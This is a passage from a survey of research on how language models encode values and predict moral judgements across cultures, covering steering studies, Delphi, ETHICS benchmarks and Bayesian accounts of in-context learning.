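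A model also has to apply general values to particular cases. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained detectors on the hidden states that models produced for abstract descriptions of ten values, including equality, discipline and curiosity. They then ran the detectors on stories about particular events. For example, a story about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary should score high for curiosity even if the word never appears. In all six models, which had three to nine billion parameters, the detectors scored text about their own value higher than text about the others.

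Steering along a detector's direction also changed which option the models chose in dilemmas, but not whether they judged an abstract description relevant to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values are stable anchors inside a model. Another possible explanation is that nearly all the abstract descriptions were clear-cut, whereas the researchers had removed the most clear-cut cases from the tests on particular events. GPT-4o also wrote and scored the detectors' training text, so the detectors reflect how GPT-4o described and scored each value.

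This method also works for values from outside Western psychology. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) reports directions for 12 Chinese social values, each of which scored at least 0.75 at telling choices that fit the value from choices that fit a competing one. Steering Qwen3-8B along these directions improved its accuracy on five of the seven ValuePrism dimensions that overlap with the 12 values. Detectors like these mostly help with f in the formula, because they show whether a value is at stake but not how much weight a culture gives it.

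#### A single direction for right and wrong

In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, Ramezani and Xu (2025) tried to reduce moral judgements much more drastically, to one direction that separates right from wrong. They studied 12 models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a linear classifier to tell acceptable acts from wrong ones in several thousand ETHICS scenarios, using only the hidden state at the last token. The best classifier, for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 82.3% of new scenarios, compared with about 52% for always choosing the more common label.

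ETHICS records only English speakers' judgements, so Ramezani and Xu compared the direction with 1,818 short stories about manners from 75 countries. In one, Emily visits her friend Nadia and gives her a bouquet with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon.

Most of the models made more mistakes when local manners conflicted with this general direction. The further an acceptable custom was from the "right" end, the more the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B tended to reject it (a correlation of −0.64). The model was also more likely to approve of unacceptable behaviour near that end (0.71). Without instruction tuning, the correlations were weaker (−0.40 and 0.33). Customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia were generally closest to the "right" end, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were furthest away. The Gemma models showed little of this pattern, except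 for the larger one after instruction tuning.

The stories only imply the country, so some of the errors may have happened because a model failed to identify it. To test whether the direction affects a model's judgements, Ramezani and Xu added it to the hidden states of Llama 2 13B while the model judged the stories. The model's overall score improved and it rejected fewer acceptable customs, but it also accepted more unacceptable ones. Making the model more likely to answer "yes" in general could have had the same result. The experiment is good evidence that the direction affects verdicts, but weaker evidence that a model's ethics interferes with its cultural knowledge.

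These models date from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones may keep local manners and general ethics further apart. But using a single direction is still a problem in the formula, because cultures can't weigh values differently if there is only one value.

#### Moving a model on the cultural map

Two axes can capture more cultural differences than one. Dang and colleagues tried to locate three small models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which has two axes, and then move them. Models often refuse survey questions or answer them neutrally, so the team turned the map's ten questions into 600 dilemmas about family, work and the law. For example, the question about the importance of religion became a choice about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The team calculated each model's position on the map from the probabilities it gave to the two options.

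The researchers used half the dilemmas to find a direction for each axis, subtracting the hidden states for the option at one end from those for the option at the other. They steered Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B towards the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. On average, combining steering with a written profile of the country brought all three models closer to the survey's coordinates than either method did alone.

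However, steering alone also moved the models along the other axis, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit along the intended one. Adding the country profile reduced this to 0.53 in Llama, but only to 0.73 in Gemma and 0.74 in Qwen. Steering with a profile also somewhat lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Gemma's score fell the most, from 60.8% to 53.0%.

Dang and colleagues point out that the axes are also correlated among people, at 0.47 across countries, which makes the result less surprising. But the correlation is a general tendency, and several Latin American countries combine traditional values with a fairly strong emphasis on self-expression. A model that cannot separate the two axes will tend to put such countries in the wrong place.

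The dilemmas are an imperfect measure of the values. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, their two sets of answers were significantly related for only six of the ten questions. So even for people, a person's view on a general value may not help much in predicting what they would choose.

### Moral particularism

The methods above assume that a value affects moral judgements in much the same way in every case. Moral particularists reject this assumption. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that a feature that makes one act better can make another worse and make no difference to a third.

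Dancy calls this the holism of reasons, and thinks it is true well beyond ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe that it is red. For someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, and is no longer even a weak reason to believe that it is red. In ethics, it is usually good to be considerate, but wiping a torturer's brow is no better for being considerate.

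The same can happen with the job abroad. A father's wish that his child should stay is normally a reason to stay, but it may be a reason to leave if he has controlled the child for years and wants to continue.

The weighted sum can handle some of this, because f depends on the situation. But w doesn't, so the formula gives a value the same weight whenever it is at stake. If Dancy is right, a value's weight, and even whether it counts for or against an action, can depend on everything else in the case. Knowing that a community ranks family duty high would then be only a rough guide to how its members would judge another family's situation.

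#### What generalists reply

Generalists think that moral judgement depends on principles. When they meet a counterexample, they can add an exception to the principle. For example, a promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or somebody extracted the promise by force, and they can keep adding exceptions until they have covered every case they can think of. Dancy objects that the absence of force only allows the promise to be a reason, and isn't itself a reason to keep it. This is a fair point about what reasons are, but it matters less to someone building a model, who needs the list of exceptions to be short enough to learn.

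The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), by Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever, describes a reply that accepts holism, the view that reasons vary with context, but holds that they may vary in regular ways. There may be a limited number of considerations that can count as reasons and a limited number of conditions that can switch them on or off. The entry also reports Selim Berker's objection that if reasons do not combine in any way that a finite rule could express, it becomes hard to understand what it means for one of them to count in favour of an act.

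Other generalists say that only the less basic reasons vary. W. D. Ross held that a few basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, always count, while other duties derive from them and apply only in some cases. This fits the example of sending money home rather well, since looking after one's parents could matter in every case, while living near them matters only as a way of looking after them. Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a compromise called weak particularism, which holds that some considerations vary and others always count the same way.

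Dancy acknowledges that the hardest objection to his view is about learning. People plainly learn from moral experience, but it is not obvious what they learn if a feature's role can change from one case to the next. He answers that they learn what to look out for and the various ways it can matter. He compares this to knowing the word "and", which competent speakers use in many ways that share no single meaning.

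Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* that right acts must share a pattern, because people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to cases they have never met. They can do this even as new facts change the judgement. Breaking a promise seems wrong, then right when it turns out to have saved a life, then wrong again when it turns out that many more people died as a result. Tsu rejects this argument in *Shapelessness and predication* and defends the claim that right acts share no pattern that we could describe without moral terms.

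#### What each view predicts

If generalists are right, a model with a good list of values and exceptions should handle most new cases, and its mistakes should show what the list lacks. A developer could add an exception for controlling parents, and later advice would improve.

If particularists are right, the developer will never finish, because the model will keep failing whenever an unfamiliar circumstance makes a familiar value count in the opposite direction. An average score on ordinary cases would hardly reveal this, since most parents who want their children nearby are not trying to control them. A better test would use pairs of cases that share a feature, such as a parent's wish to have a child nearby, where the feature supports an action in one case and counts against it in the other.

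Particularism is a stronger objection to schemes that researchers impose than to representations that a model learns. A large network need not give duty a fixed weight, since attention lets the rest of the story change how duty counts. This is fairly close to Dancy's picture of an experienced judge who notices what matters in each case.

A network's success would not prove the generalists right either. A trained network is a fixed calculation, so in a sense it contains a rule that covers every possible case. But Ridge and McKeever's entry reports general agreement that a rule does not count as a moral principle if it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Such a rule is also very hard for a user to correct. Someone advised to stay may be unable to tell whether the model gives duty too much weight or has failed to learn that sending money home counts.

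## Predicting moral judgements from few or no examples

Researchers can compare a model's moral judgements with people's without knowing how the model reached them. Most tests that do this don't specify a culture, so they measure agreement with the people who labelled the data, many of whom are North American.

### The first scores on ETHICS

In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned several transformers on ETHICS. They also tested GPT-3, a much larger model, with only a few examples in its prompt. For justice, deontology and virtue, a model earned credit only if it judged every item in a group of related items correctly. A model guessing on four yes-or-no items would get them all right one time in 16. The team also filtered a "hard" test set to make it more difficult to answer from superficial cues in the wording.

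The best fine-tuned model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the hard one. GPT-3 scored 39.3% and 32.3%, and guessing would have scored 24.2% on both.

Some of the mistakes were absurd. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to score scenarios by how pleasant they were. It gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident. The models were also poor at recognising controversial cases. When given a controversial and an uncontroversial story, the best model was less certain about the controversial one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

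### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, used far more data. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report training it on 1.7 million moral judgements from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of judgements about everyday situations, and 21,000 from ETHICS. The judges were mainly educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

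The team trace the method to the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that presenting many people with moral cases and analysing their judgements could reveal the values behind them. They built Delphi on UNICORN, a model with 11 billion parameters already trained on common-sense questions, because moral judgements often depend on practical knowledge. Deciding whether to let a child poke a coin into a socket, for example, requires knowledge of electricity. Users could enter a situation or a question, and Delphi returned a yes, a no or a short verdict such as "it's rude".

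Delphi matched the crowdworkers on 92.8% of cases held out from training. GPT-3 scored 60.2% zero-shot and 82.8% with examples in the prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% zero-shot. Delphi also handled added context fairly well. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It beat GPT-3 by 16.1 percentage points on 259 situations that the team built by adding context in this way.

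Delphi scored 86.9% after training on a thousandth of its dataset, and the rest of the data added only about six points. Most of its ability to predict these judgements therefore probably came from its earlier training on general text and common sense. Still, a thousandth of the dataset is well over a thousand examples, far more than a few cultural prompts.

Many of the remaining errors were serious. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there find it offensive, and it could give wrong answers to unusual queries, such as whether to commit genocide if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues also gave it about 8,000 statements of human rights applied to different groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them, most often for poor and homeless people, but only 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the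 right. Delphi may have interpreted some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, where poor people are often denied their rights.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) adapted standard morality questionnaires to find out which general values Delphi had picked up. In Delphi's answers, personal autonomy scored above both community and religion. Among the moral foundations, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty, which includes loyalty to family, scored lowest. This is close to what psychologists find among young Americans. Nobody had programmed Delphi to favour autonomy, so a value dataset can evidently give a model general values that its builders never wrote down. For the person with the job offer, these values would tend to favour going.

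### Retrieving similar cases

A developer can also leave the model's weights alone and use the value dataset as a library. In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022), Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman introduced a method of this kind called SimPrompting:

1. A program compares the new case with all the labelled cases in the dataset.
2. It picks out the most similar ones and copies them into the prompt, with their verdicts.
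3. The model reads these examples and gives a verdict on the new case.

To measure similarity, a program can compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If **x** and **y** are the embeddings of two cases, their similarity is

sim(**x**, **y**) = (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, and it is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. "I took a job overseas while my father was ill" would match a case about a daughter who emigrated during her mother's illness, even if the two had few words in common. But it might also match a case about an ill father and a dull holiday, because texts can be similar in meaning but differ in what matters morally.

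With SimPrompting, GPT-3 achieved a result that Albrecht and colleagues describe as supposedly "super-human". The content of the retrieved cases may not fully explain this result, because GPT-3 may already have learned many of the verdicts, and the examples may have helped partly by showing what kind of answer to give.

#### GPT-4 with a value dataset

The closest direct test of a value dataset used few-shot is a small study of GPT-4 by Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*. They varied the examples on 100 groups of four statements from the justice section, and again counted a group only if all four answers were right:

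| Examples in the prompt | Groups fully correct |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| 3 random | 70% |
| 3 similar | 69% |
| 50 random | 77% |
| 50 similar | 86% |

Fifty similar cases clearly helped. Some of their nine-point advantage over random cases could be luck, because there were only 100 groups, or could come from the researchers having developed their method on this section. GPT-4 probably wasn't just copying the verdict of the nearest case, because statements in a group have similar wording but different labels. In one group, a parent who doesn't usually nag their son nags him because he skipped school, which is reasonable, or because he cooked chicken instead of beef, which isn't.

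Adding three examples to the prompt made no difference, which weakens the case for a proposal that relies on a few cues. However, the prompt with no examples was already a question about what a "normal (American) person" would think, and GPT-4's training data included a great deal of text by Americans. Three examples might help more with a community that is less well represented in the training data.

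Rodionov and colleagues also tried something very like the abstraction step. They told GPT-4 that all the labelled answers came from a man called John and asked it to describe his personality and values. GPT-4 described him as rational and fair, with a dislike of entitlement. Adding this description to the prompt "did not work well", although they give no figures. This is probably because knowing that John is fair isn't enough to predict whether he would nag a boy for leaving his dessert. In this one informal attempt with an old model, the particular judgements were more useful than a summary of them.

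GPT-4 did far better than the models of 2020 on every section of the hard test:

| Model | Justice | Deontology | Virtue | Utilitarianism | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 11.9% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 38.2% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 67.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 76% | 88% | 88% | 86% |

Only the justice score used retrieved examples. The virtue score is for the easier task of choosing one trait out of five, and each GPT-4 score comes from a sample of only 50 to 100 items or groups. Scoring whole groups also makes the older models look worse than they were. GPT-4 judged 96% of single justice statements correctly, and a model with that accuracy would get all four of a group of independent statements right about 85% of the time (0.96⁴).

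### Prompts that name values

A prompt can also contain general values or a moral theory instead of examples. In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) tried this on 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters, using four datasets that included ValuePrism and the deontology section of ETHICS. On two of the models, they tried all 32 pairings of four value systems with eight ethical theories. The best pair combined Schwartz's ten values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and the duties that come with relationships.

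They then compared three kinds of prompt with one that asked only for a verdict. Asking the model to reason before answering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Asking it to reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics raised accuracy by 3.7 points, so the values themselves seem to have added almost nothing on average. Telling the model to reason from first principles, but leaving it to find its own premises, raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

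Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026), in *ProMoral-Bench*, got a more mixed result with stronger models from 2025. They used short ETHICS cases and a harder dataset called Scruples, which consists of disputes from the same Reddit forum as the longer ETHICS stories. In Scruples the model has to choose between five verdicts: the author is at fault, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or there isn't enough information. The table gives accuracy on ETHICS, then on Scruples:

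| Model | No examples | Five examples | Prompt based on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% / 50.3% | 95.2% / 53.5% | 89.3% / 55.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.7% / 54.6% | 93.9% / 57.1% | 88.7% / 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% / 34.8% | 91.2% / 47.3% | 88.3% / 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 87.7% / 49.3% | 91.9% / 58.7% | 87.0% / 57.1% |

The prompt based on values lowered every model's score on ETHICS and raised every model's score on Scruples. A plausible explanation is that discussing values helps with the real disputes in Scruples, where there is something to weigh, but can only confuse the clear-cut cases in ETHICS. The two datasets also use different labels, which may explain part of the pattern.

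Accuracy also depended on which guiding value the prompt named. When Thomas and colleagues replaced conformity with self-direction, Claude's accuracy on Scruples fell by 6.6 points.

Five examples helped little on ETHICS, except with DeepSeek, but they helped all four models on Scruples, raising Gemini's score by 12.5 points. Thomas and colleagues warn that the examples came from the same dataset as the test cases, which may have inflated the result. This matters less for the proposal, because its cues are supposed to come from the community whose judgements the model has to predict. However, some of the gain probably came just from seeing how the five labels are used, since Claude did 2.7 points worse when its examples included only two of them.

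### Changing the wording

Albrecht and colleagues distrusted their own high score. They found that they could get GPT-3 to label harmless acts as bad and harmful ones as harmless by rewording the cases, and that larger models made these mistakes with higher confidence. People also made many errors on the reworded cases, but for other reasons, such as misreading or different cultural assumptions.

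In a later post, *The state of LLM ethical decision-making*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues report that GPT-4 got most of the reworded cases right. In one case it got wrong, it classified poking someone an inch to the right of the bridge of the nose as safe because it failed to infer that the eye is there.

The wording of the question could still greatly affect GPT-4's accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues found that it judged 95% of short commonsense stories correctly when they asked whether the act was ethically acceptable, but only 78% when they asked whether the author did the right thing. On the long Reddit stories, the second question worked better. Some of this difference is reasonable, since an act can be acceptable without being the right thing to do.

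Plain paraphrases seem to cause less trouble for recent models. One scenario in *ProtectionBench*, a set of questions about what to protect first, has rain starting to fall on an unframed watercolour and a healthy spaniel in a waterproof coat. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports that models' choices held up when the researchers paraphrased 262 of these questions, but cautions that other rewordings might have an effect.

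The form of a question still biases some models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates several ways a yes-or-no format can affect a verdict. On one measure, GPT-5.6 Luna's bias was 0.42 without extended reasoning and 0.32 with a little. GPT-5.5's bias was 0.10 without extended reasoning and indistinguishable from zero with a lot.

How someone tells the story may affect a model's verdict more than how they phrase the question. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on dilemmas that they retold without changing the underlying conflict. The models changed their verdicts most often when they had originally blamed nobody. The job abroad is probably a case like this. A daughter who begins with her father's fall on the stairs might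 get different advice from one who begins with ten years of applications, even if their situations are the same.

### Recall and new cases

A model can score well on ETHICS without being able to judge a new situation. The dataset has been public since 2020, so newer models may have been trained on the test items and their labels. Rodionov and colleagues call GPT-4's results impressive on the assumption that it wasn't trained on them, but they couldn't check this.

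A model that has never seen the items can do well by knowing common verdicts. Stealing is usually wrong and helping a friend is usually good, and most short cases contain nothing that would reverse this. People rely on such knowledge too, so using it is legitimate, but it doesn't help when an unusual detail changes the verdict.

If held-out cases really were absent from training, a model can't have answered them by remembering those particular items. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations if they come from the same source as the training data. Delphi, for example, scored 92.8% on cases from the same collections it had learned from, so many of them probably closely resembled cases in its training data.

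Small edits are a better check on both kinds of recall. Thomas and colleagues made 200 pairs, each containing an ETHICS item and a slightly altered version of it. Half the changes reversed the correct verdict, such as replacing the shampoo put in someone's coffee with sugar, and the other half left it unchanged. Without examples, GPT-4.1 scored 98.0% on the originals and 94.5% on the altered versions. The other three models lost between 4.5 and 5.5 points. These drops may be partly due to memory of the originals, or the altered cases may be harder. But models that relied mainly on memory would have lost much more.

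Clear-cut cases are therefore no longer very difficult for models. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) notes that studies have found models resemble people when there is little ambiguity, but are uncertain or show exaggerated biases in complex cases. The Scruples scores fit this well, although a model that disagrees with a few hundred Reddit users about a family quarrel may be right.

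### Grading the reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for reasons as well as verdicts. Two people can agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why, and their reasons will affect how they judge the next case. The researchers chose 500 ETHICS items that depended on moral considerations and collected new judgements of each from three people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88% to 89% of the items. The people agreed with one another 88% of the time, so the models had little room to improve.

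The models' reasons differed from people's more than their judgements did. In one item, someone says they don't need to pay cash at a toll booth because they stole the car. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the deontology items, people's most common reason was "irrelevant" (38%), and the models' was "morally wrong" (57%). The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less often than people did.

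This could matter for the frail parent. If the child once promised to come home when needed, a model that responds mainly to harm may treat a good carer as the solution, while the parent feels betrayed. But the evidence is fairly weak. People often disagreed about reasons too. When two people chose moral principles for a deontology item, their choices had an average overlap of 0.27, where 1 would be identical choices. The overlap between people and models was only slightly lower, at 0.24. There were also only five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

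*MoReBench* (2025) grades reasoning without requiring a particular verdict. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, many of them from DailyDilemmas, and 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the answers. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful to an answer) to +3 (critically important). For the job abroad, an expert might give +3 for considering what the parent wants, +2 for noticing the burden on the sister, and −3 for advising the child to leave without arranging any care. An answer that meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones scores 100.

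To check that the criteria didn't favour one side, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. Half of the dilemmas remain private so that developers can't train on them. The marking is less reliable because it is done by another language model, whose agreement with human experts was good but far from perfect (an F1 score of about 76%, where 100% is a perfect match).

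Across models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about the dilemmas. The models also favoured some moral theories, particularly utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found a similar preference in newer models. It had five families of models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, name the theory behind each of their verdicts. In every family, at least three quarters of the answers were utilitarian or deontological, and care ethics was rare.

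Models do well when they can suggest their own solutions. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scored answers to dilemmas out of 100 on 14 ethical criteria. GPT-5 averaged 89, Claude Sonnet 4.5 83 and people 74. People's lowest score was 59, for practical wisdom, on which GPT-5 scored 79. This is encouraging for the example of the job abroad, where the best advice may well be to ask for a later starting date.

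However, ratings of moral advice depend on who gives them. Scientific American described an earlier study in which 900 people recruited online rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column. The experts behind MoReBench know far more moral philosophy than these raters, but 83% of them came from the United States, Britain or Canada. Under their criteria, an answer may earn credit for respecting the child's independence even in a family where nobody, including the child, would have thought to mention independence.

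## Inferring a culture from a few examples in the prompt

A user who wants advice that suits a particular family can put a few of the local community's judgements in the prompt and let the model infer the rest. Researchers often treat this as an inference problem, where the examples are evidence about which culture the user has in mind and the model should answer as people in that culture probably would.

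### Examples as evidence

On this account, the model's prediction is an average over the cultures it learned about in training:

P(answer | case, examples) = Σ P(c | examples) × P(answer | case, c)

The sum runs over every culture *c*. P(c | examples) is the probability that *c* is the right culture, given the examples, and P(answer | case, c) is the probability that someone from *c* would give that answer in that case. Suppose that, after seeing the examples, a model assigns 70% probability to a culture where 90% of people would tell the child to stay with the frail parent, and 30% to a culture where 20% would. The model should then give "stay" a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

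Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives P(c | examples). The model starts with a prior, the probability it gives each culture before reading any examples. It multiplies this by the probability that people in the culture would produce each example, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This assumes that the examples are independent within a culture.

Say a model starts at 90% for its default culture and 10% for the target, so that the odds on the target are 1 to 9. If each example is twice as likely under the target, each one doubles the odds. Four examples bring them to 16 to 9, and eight bring them to 256 to 9. If each example is only 1.1 times as likely, progress is much slower:

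| Examples | Target's probability if each is twice as likely | Target's probability if each is 1.1 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 14% |
| 8 | 97% | 19% |
| 24 | Almost 100% | 52% |

The general rule comes from taking logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. Each example adds the log of its likelihood ratio, meaning its probability under the target divided by its probability under the default. The target passes 50% when these additions outweigh the head start that the default had, so the number of examples needed is

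n = log(P(default) / P(target)) / (average log likelihood ratio per example)

With natural logs, the head start is log 9, or 2.20. Dividing it by log 2 (0.69) gives 3.2, so the model needs four examples. Dividing it by log 1.1 (0.095) gives just over 23, so the model needs 24.

A strong default is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the number of examples needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of its odds. If the model initially gave its default a probability of 99.9%, it would need ten of the stronger examples instead of four. Weak examples are a bigger problem, since it would need 73 of them. Most cultures do start out less likely than the default. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, a 2025 comparison of models with the World Values Survey, found that models match only a few countries well.

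The survey answers about duty to parents give real examples of likelihood ratios. Agreement was 98% in Egypt and 48% in Germany, so one person's agreement is about twice as likely to come from Egypt as from Germany. An answer of "agree strongly" is nearly eight times as likely to come from Egypt. A single disagreement is about 90 times as likely to come from Germany, which would more than outweigh the evidence from six people's agreement.

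How the user writes these answers down matters a lot. In both countries, more people agreed than disagreed, so a prompt that gives only the more common view would contain the same line for Egypt and Germany. The model couldn't tell from that line which country the user meant.

### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

The formula describes a model's behaviour, though researchers disagree about how well it fits. It doesn't require the network to contain a list of cultures with a probability for each.

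Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model learns from the examples in a prompt by inferring what they have in common. During training, a model predicts the next words of a document better if it infers what kind of document it is, and it can do the same with a prompt. They reproduced in-context learning in small models trained on artificial text, along with some of its oddities. Changing the order of the examples could change the answer, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving a few.

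The best fit to the calculation comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a person with an unusual outlook, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning, and measured how likely the model was to continue in character. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Leaving out a term for steering, their formula is

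log odds on the outlook = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log of the prior odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of each example, and α makes later examples count for less. The full formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

The discount α can greatly increase the number of examples a model needs. If α were 0.5, for example, evidence would grow with the square root of the number of examples. The model that needed four strong examples would then need 11, and the one that needed 24 weak ones would need 532.

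This is good evidence that Bayes' rule describes how examples shift a model on average, but weaker evidence about any single prompt, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts. They also tested one outlook against its absence, which is much simpler than choosing among dozens of overlapping cultures.

The main evidence against the Bayesian account comes from *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024). The paper tests models using the fact that a Bayesian learner can't learn anything from examples it made up itself. Suppose a model reads four judgements from a village and predicts another villager's view. If it first invents a fifth judgement, its prediction may change, but over many such inventions the changes should average out. They didn't always do so in Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, particularly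 over long sequences. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's should.

Those models are now old, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely. But *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) still found order effects when models estimated the chance of a conviction as evidence came in. Their estimates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when prompted to use the rule. If cultural cues work the same way, a user who gives three informative examples and then a trivial one may get worse results than with the first three alone.

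Reasoning before answering seems to help a great deal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested five models on a version of Twenty Questions and on a made-up science task in which the model runs experiments to identify a protein. Without reasoning, all five strayed far from Bayes' rule on both tasks. With reasoning, the three models that supported it came very close to the exact answer on the simpler protein task, and Gemma 4 31B's beliefs in Twenty Questions stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

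The arithmetic is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a current reasoning model. The prompt in the protein task gave the model every probability it needed, but a cultural prompt gives none, so the model has to estimate how common it is in each culture to admire a son who gave up his studies for his mother.

### Cultures that the examples cannot separate

Examples about one subject may carry no information about another. Suppose two communities both expect children to look after their parents, but only one accepts money sent from abroad as a way of doing it. The cues about the admired son, the care home and the unmarried woman's flat would fit both equally well. Each example's likelihood ratio between the two communities would be 1, and its log 0, so a model couldn't tell them apart however many such examples it saw.

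Suppose a model starts by assigning a probability of 90% to its default, 6% to the community that accepts money and 4% to the one that doesn't. Eight examples, each twice as likely in either community as under the default, would change these to about 3%, 58% and 39%. The model has nearly ruled out its default, but it still favours the community that accepts money by three to two, as it did before reading the examples. If it then advises the child to take the job and send money home, it is relying on its prior. One example of how people regard an emigrant who sends money would help more than another eight about care homes.

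A model that only reads the examples in its prompt is limited to what the user thought to mention, but it could also ask questions. The people who played Twenty Questions in Filbry and colleagues' study chose their own questions. The best question is the one whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most, which here would be a question about emigrants.

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that subjects differ in this way. They turned the World Values Survey into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". A model read up to 200 statements that one respondent had chosen and predicted the same person's choices on 39 other questions. The test was on individuals rather than cultures, but the inference works the same way.

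With 200 statements, GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37.2% to 72.8%, so it could evidently use a person's other answers to predict their religious values. The statements didn't improve its accuracy on economic values, which went from 58.3% to 58.0%, or on happiness and well-being, which went from 79.7% to 78.6%.

Overall, GPT-4o scored 54.8% with no statements, 60.6% with 50 and 63.5% with 200. This is a small gain for so many examples, and always choosing the most common answer worldwide would have scored 65.0%. The statements contained much more information than GPT-4o used. Jiang and colleagues reached 73.7% by finding the people in the survey whose answers most resembled the respondent's and taking a majority vote among them. This method drew on tens of thousands of other respondents, whose answers show precisely which values go together, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024,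 had only what it had learned from text.

### Cultures that the model does not know

Even if the model identifies the culture perfectly, its answer still depends on the second part of the formula, P(answer | case, c). If the model learned a false picture of that culture in training, more examples only make it more confident in using that picture. A culture entirely missing from training is harder still. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) describes the general difficulty of finding the right concept when everything the model learned in training makes the examples improbable.

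Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, showed that models can misjudge a culture's morals even when they don't have to infer the culture. They asked models how acceptable various acts are in a named country. GPT-3's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the moral ratings of a group of English speakers, but only 0.41 with ratings from 55 countries in the World Values Survey. GPT-3 was more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest.

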